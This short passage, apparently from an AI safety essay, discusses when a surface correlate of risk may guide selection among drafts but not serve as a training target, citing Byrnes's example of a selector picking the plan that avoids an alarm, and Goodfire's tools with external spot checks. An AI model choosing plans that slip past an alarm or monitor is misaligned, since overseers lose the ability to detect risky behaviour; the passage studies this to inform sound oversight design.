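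If the risk depends on the mechanism, a surface correlate can be acceptable for choosing among a few drafts but not as a training target. Similarly, in Byrnes's example of the two plans, a selector may pick the plan that avoids the alarm, but without training that choice does not make the plan more likely next time. Goodfire's division of tools would also suit inference, where it would mean using the external spot checks suggested earlier for closed loops.
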